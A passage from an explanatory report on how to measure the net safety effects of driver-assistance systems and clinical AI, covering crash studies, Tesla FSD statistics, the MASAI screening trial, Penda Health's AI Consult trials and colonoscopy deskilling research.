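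Partial automation can easily be credited with a reduction in crashes that has another cause. An older study, *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), compared crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. On highways, cars with Nissan's partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with emergency braking alone. The difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system.

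The advantage of the cars with automation was not larger on highways, as it should have been if the automation were preventing the crashes. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, since the cars with automation generally had better ones, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes on highways was greater in the dark. BMWs with partial automation had no significant advantage over BMWs that only had lane departure prevention. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, but this doesn't show that it has no effect, and newer systems may work better.

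Newer insurance data do show large benefits from packages of features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, of 2015–2023 Mazdas. Cars with only front emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, while those with the largest package had 39% fewer. Injury claims were 9% and 21% lower, respectively, although the 21% difference wasn't statistically significant.

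Those gains are weak evidence about the effect of automated steering. Much of the improvement came from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents minor crashes in car parks, and from emergency braking that also detects pedestrians. The larger packages also had newer versions of the older features. An alert for tired or distracted drivers added no measurable benefit, perhaps because it works only after about 20 minutes of faster driving.

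### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in 2024 show how partial automation can fail when drivers don't pay attention. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

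The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the car's screen. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and gives a warning when the driver looks away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The driver could therefore look away most of the time without a warning.

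The Philadelphia driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. Ford's camera system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. BlueCruise also let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

These three deaths don't measure the harm BlueCruise added, because an impaired driver going 27 mph over the limit might well have crashed without it. The San Antonio crash is a better example of harm from automation, since few people could look away from the road that much while steering for themselves.

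NTSB also identified faults that Ford can fix, and recommended that the company's system add up short distractions over time and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. Better emergency braking could also help when drivers fail to supervise the system. The Fords' braking systems probably couldn't handle a stationary car at that speed in the dark, but a federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 requires braking to engage in such cases. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph could slow to about 39 mph before impact if it braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to research it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

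### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, partially automates driving, including on city streets. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports the company's best-known safety claim and the political response to it. "Ten times safer" would mean 90% fewer crashes, a far larger reduction than independent researchers have found for any driver-assistance package. The comparison behind such claims has several problems.

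The first is the type of road. Suppose people have 1 major collision per million miles on highways and 3 on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on highways. Their average is 2.4. If a system has the same collision rate as people on each type of road but does 64% of its driving on highways, its average is 1.72, so it appears 28% safer.

The 64% is realistic. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous critic's analysis of Tesla's reports, puts non-highway driving at 36% of miles in the November 2025 report and 42% in the October 2026 one. In the example, that change would raise the system's average collision rate by 7% even if its rate on each kind of road stayed the same.

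Motorhead argues that Tesla's systems are getting worse, because crashes have grown faster than miles driven. In federal records for January to September, crashes in which an airbag went off rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere. But the shift towards city driving would also raise the overall crash rate per mile. An analyst needs crash counts and miles driven for each type of road over the same months to separate the two explanations.

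The cars and their drivers also differ from the national average. The average US car is more than 12 years old, according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla's figures, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), give an idea of how much these differences matter. Teslas driven manually, without active safety features, had one major collision per 855,000 miles, compared with one per 660,000 for all US drivers. That is 23% fewer collisions per mile.

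Drivers also take over from FSD when they see trouble coming. A letter published by Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash against manual driving. Even with a longer window, the record measures the software together with the driver supervising it, so it can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

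Federal crash counts can't settle whether driver assistance leads people to take more risks, because the counts depend on how much crash data each company's cars transmit. According to the NTSB, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes with partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all such reports, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks after it happened.

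Tesla has addressed some of these problems in its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for European approval. The dashboard separates collision rates by road type and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas. According to EVWire, Tesla's North American data for 2025 show 45% fewer major collisions with FSD on highways, 69% fewer on main roads, 50% fewer on urban roads and 40% fewer on local streets. These reductions are large, but much smaller than 90%. Drivers may also choose FSD for good weather or light traffic, and those who use it most may differ from other Tesla owners.

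A comparison like the Texas one would avoid that choice by counting all crashes per Tesla, whether or not FSD was on. This is possible in Europe because countries approved the system at different times. According to zecar, the Netherlands approved it on April 10, 2026, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed. Tesla's European figures compare FSD with manual driving in those five countries after approval. Researchers could instead compare the change in each country's total Tesla crash rate with the change in countries still waiting for approval. The result would include crashes by drivers who had grown careless, even if they were driving manually at the time.

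## Comparing whole systems in trials: AI in medicine

Drivers choose their cars and decide when to turn the software on, so it is hard to separate the effect of driver assistance from the kind of people who use it. In medicine, researchers can often avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without an AI system.

### What random assignment measures

Random assignment makes the patients or clinicians with the AI similar, on average, to those without it. The control group serves as the counterfactual baseline, so researchers don't have to build a human benchmark the way analysts do for robotaxis.

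The difference in harm between the two groups includes the effects of people's reactions to the AI. If doctors read scans less carefully because a program has already checked them, the harm from their extra mistakes is counted in the AI group. Like the Texas comparison of car crashes, the trial measures D − R + B as a single number, plus any harm that shifts to other parts of the same patients' care.

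That number covers only the outcomes that researchers count in the people they follow. Clinicians may lose skills over several years, long after a trial has ended. The AI may also attract patients who would not otherwise have sought care, or take up staff time that other people needed. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a fault harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 patients in its AI group has a 39% chance of including at least one case.

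### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing what the program had flagged as suspicious, but only after reading the image themselves (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected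 in the Mammography Screening*).

The trial therefore compared two whole ways of screening. Screening in the AI group used a program and dropped most second readings. The results can't show how well the program would work alongside two radiologists, or how many cancers a single radiologist would miss without it.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, while others grew after the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group. Multiplying these rates by the number of women in each group gives about 82 and 93 cases.

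| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
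| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The case numbers are consistent with the published sensitivities, since 338 ÷ (338 + 82) is 80.5% and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) is 73.8%.

A log of AI-attributed incidents could list all 82 interval cancers in the AI group as cancers that AI-supported screening missed, but none of the 93 in the ordinary screening group. Reviewers might still learn a lot from the 82 cases, for example if the program had given many of them low scores.

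The trial's design could hide deskilling. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. This kept the readers' ability equal across the groups. But if working with the AI had made the radiologists worse at reading without it, the control group's results would have been worse, and the AI would have looked better than it was.

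### What non-inferiority means

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but chance could easily explain the difference. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 93 interval cancers, so the confidence interval runs from about 33 fewer cancers to 17 more. If the two methods were equally good, about 41% of trials like this one would show a difference at least as large.

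The researchers designed MASAI as a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount. Before the trial began, they set that amount at 20% more interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial met its goal. This result makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening leads to over 20% more interval cancers, but it does not establish that it reduces them.

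This can be enough to justify a change that has other advantages. AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. But 20% of 93 is about 19 women, and whether 19 more late diagnoses would be acceptable in return for fewer readings is a moral judgement as much as a statistical one.

The trial also met its goal only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the top of the confidence interval would have been about 21% by the usual approximation, and the trial would have missed its goal even though the two groups' totals would still have looked similar.

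Some coverage presented the 12% reduction as established. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI-assisted screening had "achieved a 12% reduction" and quoted a radiologist who called it clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. A real 12% reduction would be valuable, but a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

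### Overdiagnosis

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but women weren't necessarily better off. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that do her no good. Neither the interval cancer rate nor specificity measures this harm. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer, so finding it counts as a correct detection and raises sensitivity.

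Doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. The AI may have helped find them long before they would have caused harm, which could save lives, or some might never have caused harm.

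Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of that increase was in high-grade cancers, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern. The other 53 were invasive, and most of the invasive increase was in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI probably helps find clinically relevant cancers earlier.

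The European panel also takes the small, node-negative cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but this is weak evidence because overdiagnosed invasive cancers would usually be small and node-negative too. A better sign is that 21 of the extra invasive cancers were not luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook.

Suppose 15 of the 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed (an invented figure). Fifteen women would have had treatment they didn't need, and 11 fewer would have had an interval cancer. The balance would depend on how much the other 61 women gained from an earlier diagnosis, which the trial has not measured.

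Later screening rounds could help settle this. If the AI mostly finds cancers early, the control group's total should catch up as its remaining cancers are found. If the AI causes overdiagnosis, part of the gap should remain. The comparison would work only if both groups had the same kind of screening from then on.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points things out in images. Advice on diagnosis and treatment is harder to study because it covers so many conditions and patients can be harmed in so many ways.

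Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where *clinical officers*, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Its AI Consult program uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

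*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout in which Penda gave the program to a random half of its clinicians. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI funded it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

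Those percentages are weak evidence about harm, because a 13% fall in treatment errors need not mean a 13% fall in harm. The published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% of visits with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those it reached in the control group were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the errors apparently made no difference that patients noticed within eight days, though some could matter later, such as a missed case of anaemia.

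Staff also filed seven patient safety reports about the AI group and five about the control group. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, although the AI group looks slightly worse by incident count alone.

The reports were unusually informative because the program also ran silently for the control group, so reviewers could see what it would have told those clinicians. In three of the five control cases, it had produced red alerts that might have prevented the error, including one for a young adult with chest pain who later died. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the program recommended giving oxygen. That happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers still can't know whether following the advice would have saved either patient.

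### Patient outcomes in the 2026 trial

A second trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. "Treatment failure" included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

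Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Adjustment could change the direction of the result because the researchers had randomised clinicians, not individual patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. If a clinic like that has sicker patients, their poor results count against the AI in the raw comparison. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one that also appears in the raw totals. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted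 that it was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the AI group had more failures in the raw totals.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. An effect too small for a trial to detect can still be well worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the trial's patients were typical, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year.

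The same problem affects evidence of safety. The paper's abstract calls the AI assistance safe, and reviewers linked no serious adverse event to it. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The uncertainty interval for that comparison runs from 70% lower odds with AI to 94% higher. Unlike MASAI, the trial had no non-inferiority margin for harm, and the researchers warn against treating the result as evidence of equal safety.

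Even if the AI seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,560, at 95% confidence. Over 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients. The true number may well be zero, but the trial is too small to show that.

Another difficulty was that clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. One user in the earlier study said that improvements in clinical notes had spread to colleagues without the AI. If the AI's effects spread to the control group, a trial understates them, whether they are benefits or harms.

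### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Benchmarks make it easier to look for rare errors because they can test an AI on many cases without risk to patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers altered identifying details and added 1,000 variants.

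Three doctors rated each possible action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefit outweighed its harm. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower as harmful advice. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out a suitable antibiotic would be a harmful omission, and recommending opioids would be harmful advice.

Following the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Gringras likewise found more omission than harmful advice in all six models tested on IatroBench, although that benchmark scores the two on different scales.

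Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every language model did better. But these patients' doctors were already seeking specialist advice, so the right baseline is what those doctors would have done without AI, rather than doing nothing.

The researchers tested this with 101 American doctors, who wrote plans for six cases each. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, in varying order. The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but these still scored below the plans of the leading models working alone. In the chats, the AI had suggested many suitable actions that the doctors left out. If the doctors had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's.

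The gap between doctors and models may be smaller in practice. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it, and a busy doctor may not write down routine advice that a language model spells out. The study also measured written plans, so it could not show whether any patient would have done better.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict the result

A person who uses an AI adviser has to give it the right information, understand the answer and decide whether to follow it. The chance of a correct final decision can be written as:

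correct decisions = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Here *a* is how often the AI's advice is right, *f* is how often the person decides correctly when the advice is right, and *r* is how often the person decides correctly when the advice is wrong. Suppose doctors alone are right 70% of the time (all figures in this example are invented).

| | AI advice right (*a*) | Right decision after good advice (*f*) | Right decision after bad advice (*r*) | Correct decisions |
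|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 75% | 40% | 71.5% |
| More accurate AI | 95% | 75% | 40% | 73.3% |
| Better use of the same AI | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85.0% |

The original AI is right far more often than the doctors but barely helps them. Making it more accurate adds less than two percentage points, while helping doctors use it better adds more than 13. Greater accuracy can even make results worse if people come to trust the AI so much that they stop checking it, because *r* then falls.

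Penda's experience fits this pattern. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the main period, errors fell by 12.7%. The program used GPT-4o throughout, although Penda had also improved its speed and instructions during the first month. In the later trial, which didn't add incentives to use the program, experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%.

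Members of the public have even more trouble using medical advice from AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

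Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who did not use the models, did significantly better than those who did, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. On the more important question of what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. People chose correctly around 43% of the time, with or without the models.

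The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with 94.9% when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Many users also left the relevant condition out of their final answers even though the model had mentioned it. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

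Ordinary tests did not predict these results. On some topics the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions while people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human users with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Today's models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing details, so the 34.5% is weak evidence about current chatbots. A new exam score would not show how much users' results have improved. Repeating the trial could measure that improvement among people who have already decided to consult a chatbot. To estimate net harm across the population, researchers would also need to know how many users would otherwise have searched the web, waited,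 or called a doctor.

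## Checking for lost skill: colonoscopy

Doctors who get used to working with AI may become worse at working without it. This deskilling would harm patients examined without AI, perhaps because the system is down or the clinic has too few machines. If a doctor working without AI misses a growth that they would have spotted a year earlier, nobody records an AI incident, because no AI took part in the examination. In the identity for net harm, the missed growth belongs to B, along with the extra risks that drivers take when they feel protected.

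A trial can also hide this harm if the same doctors treat both groups, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. To detect it, researchers have to compare how well doctors work without AI with how well they would have worked had they never used it. The most direct attempts come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths such as polyps. AI software draws a box around possible polyps on the video.

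### The adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and removing it prevents that. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a patient with five counts the same as a patient with one.

Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop cancer before their next examination. A large study cited in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* linked each extra percentage point to a 3% lower risk of these cancers. If that relationship is causal, a fall of 6 points would raise the risk by about 20%. In *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program*, which covers 172,536 colonoscopies, hospitals with high detection rates did 29% of the examinations but had 12% of the later cancers. Detection rates rose over the years, so part of that gap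 may reflect shorter follow-up of patients at the high-rate hospitals.

These studies compare doctors or hospitals, and those with high detection rates probably inspect the bowel more thoroughly. AI could raise the rate without making anyone more thorough. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial among doctors who already had high rates, found that the extra adenomas detected with AI were mostly tiny, and that doctors found about as many advanced ones with AI as without it.

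### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI in late 2021. A trial at the centres turned the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centres installed the AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

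| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, all | 1,382 | 331 | 24.0% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the whole fall, doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 patients that they would have found with the skill they had a few months earlier.

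The loss may have been limited to less dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before they began using the AI and 0.063 afterwards, and the number of cancers they found rose from 6 to 8. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of about half.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't randomise the introduction of AI. At about the same time, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The later group was younger, which lowers detection, but also included more men, which raises it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding hardly changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why more than a third of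 the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Workload is another possible explanation. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose by 74%, and a hurried doctor may withdraw the camera faster and see less. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times. However, the doctors weren't necessarily busier, because the extra examinations filled time previously spent on screening.

The fall also varied between centres. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that started highest, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without the centre where the rate fell most, the drop is 4.5 points, and its confidence interval just includes zero.

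Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other trends were unlikely to have changed such experienced doctors' abilities so quickly, but the same argument applies to AI. A change in attention is more plausible than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. In another experiment they cite, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

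In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable reading. If AI reliably points out polyps, doctors may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. This is possible, but in the Polish data the detection rate with AI on was also below the original 28.4%, so there was no gain in detection to offset the loss.

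Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that better studies are needed to determine whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the fall is large enough to worry about but the change in patients could explain much of it.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

The main evidence against a loss of skill comes from one Japanese centre. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors there for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total that rose when detection was above a target and fell when it was below. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or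 more improved, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this robust evidence against deskilling, though it noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also said the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but that study included none. The result offers some reassurance that detection does not decline steadily over several years. It is weaker evidence on whether AI lowered detection below what it would otherwise have been, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a modest loss.

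The Japanese data led to a different dispute in February 2026. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI. They suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the figures as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it for cancers, and 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas.

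Those percentages overstate the difference. They match the published counts only if they are shares of all growths found, and doctors found roughly 2,400 growths with AI and 1,720 without it. The two groups had equal numbers of patients, so the counts are a better comparison. The counts of high-grade adenomas were almost the same, at 72 with AI and 79 without.

They found 16 cancers with AI and 31 without, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, a size that even a distracted doctor would probably notice. The Japanese team's explanation, that the patients differed in ways the matching didn't account for, seems more likely.

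In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists did before using AI, while using it and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
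|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who started with the lowest rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate but not a smaller one.

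Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed. If so, the doctors most at risk would be those who use AI only on some days, and many clinics are likely to use it that way.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning mentioned earlier, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

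Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results, but it included only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials, found that AI helps these two groups while they are using it. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

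### How much use makes up for the loss

Suppose the Polish fall is real and AI caused all of it. A clinic could still find as many patients with adenomas as before if its doctors used AI often enough and it helped them enough. If doctors use AI in a share *u* of colonoscopies and detect adenomas in *p*% of those, the clinic's overall rate is:

overall detection = *u* × *p* + (1 − *u*) × 22.4

For this to be at least 28.4%, the share must be:

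*u* ≥ (28.4 − 22.4) ÷ (*p* − 22.4)

The answer depends heavily on *p*. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomised trials and estimates that ENDO-AID, the system used in Poland, raises detection by 26%, with an interval from 14% to 40%. Other trials found much smaller gains. In one with 1,373 patients, summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the detection rate was 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without, a relative gain of 1.5%.

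| Assumption about detection with AI | *p* | Minimum share of colonoscopies with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 26% above the original 28.4% | 35.8% | 45% |
| 14% above 28.4% | 32.4% | 60% |
| 1.5% above 28.4% | 28.8% | More than 90% |
| 26% above the later 22.4% | 28.2% | Impossible |
| The Polish rate with AI on | 25.3% | Impossible |

When *p* is below 28.4%, the formula gives a share above 100%, which means that even if doctors used AI for every patient, they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before AI was introduced. With the Polish study's figures, using AI every time would leave the detection rate 3.1 percentage points below the old rate.

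In the Polish study, the main measure was the adenoma detection rate. The overall rate, which includes colonoscopies with AI, fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. But one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the paper to indicate that AI "still spots more cancers overall".

It is tempting to take *p* directly from a trial, but patients differ too much. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, cite a pooled rate of 44.0% with AI, which would reduce the minimum share to 28%. But doctors in those trials found adenomas in 35.9% of patients without AI, so there was more to find. (Maas and colleagues' own trial, with experienced endoscopists, found no significant gain.)

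The first and fourth rows of the table add the same 26% gain to different baselines. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI had already made doctors in the trials' control groups worse. If so, the 26% is a gain over weakened performance, and AI does little more than return doctors to their earlier level. If the control groups were performing normally, the first row is closer to the truth.

The size of the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate without AI is also uncertain. With *p* at 35.8%, the minimum share would be 18% if the true fall were 1.6 percentage points and 59% if it were 10.5. The formula also fixes the detection rate without AI at 22.4%, however often doctors use AI. The Polish doctors used it in 53% of colonoscopies, and heavier use might lower their rate without it further.

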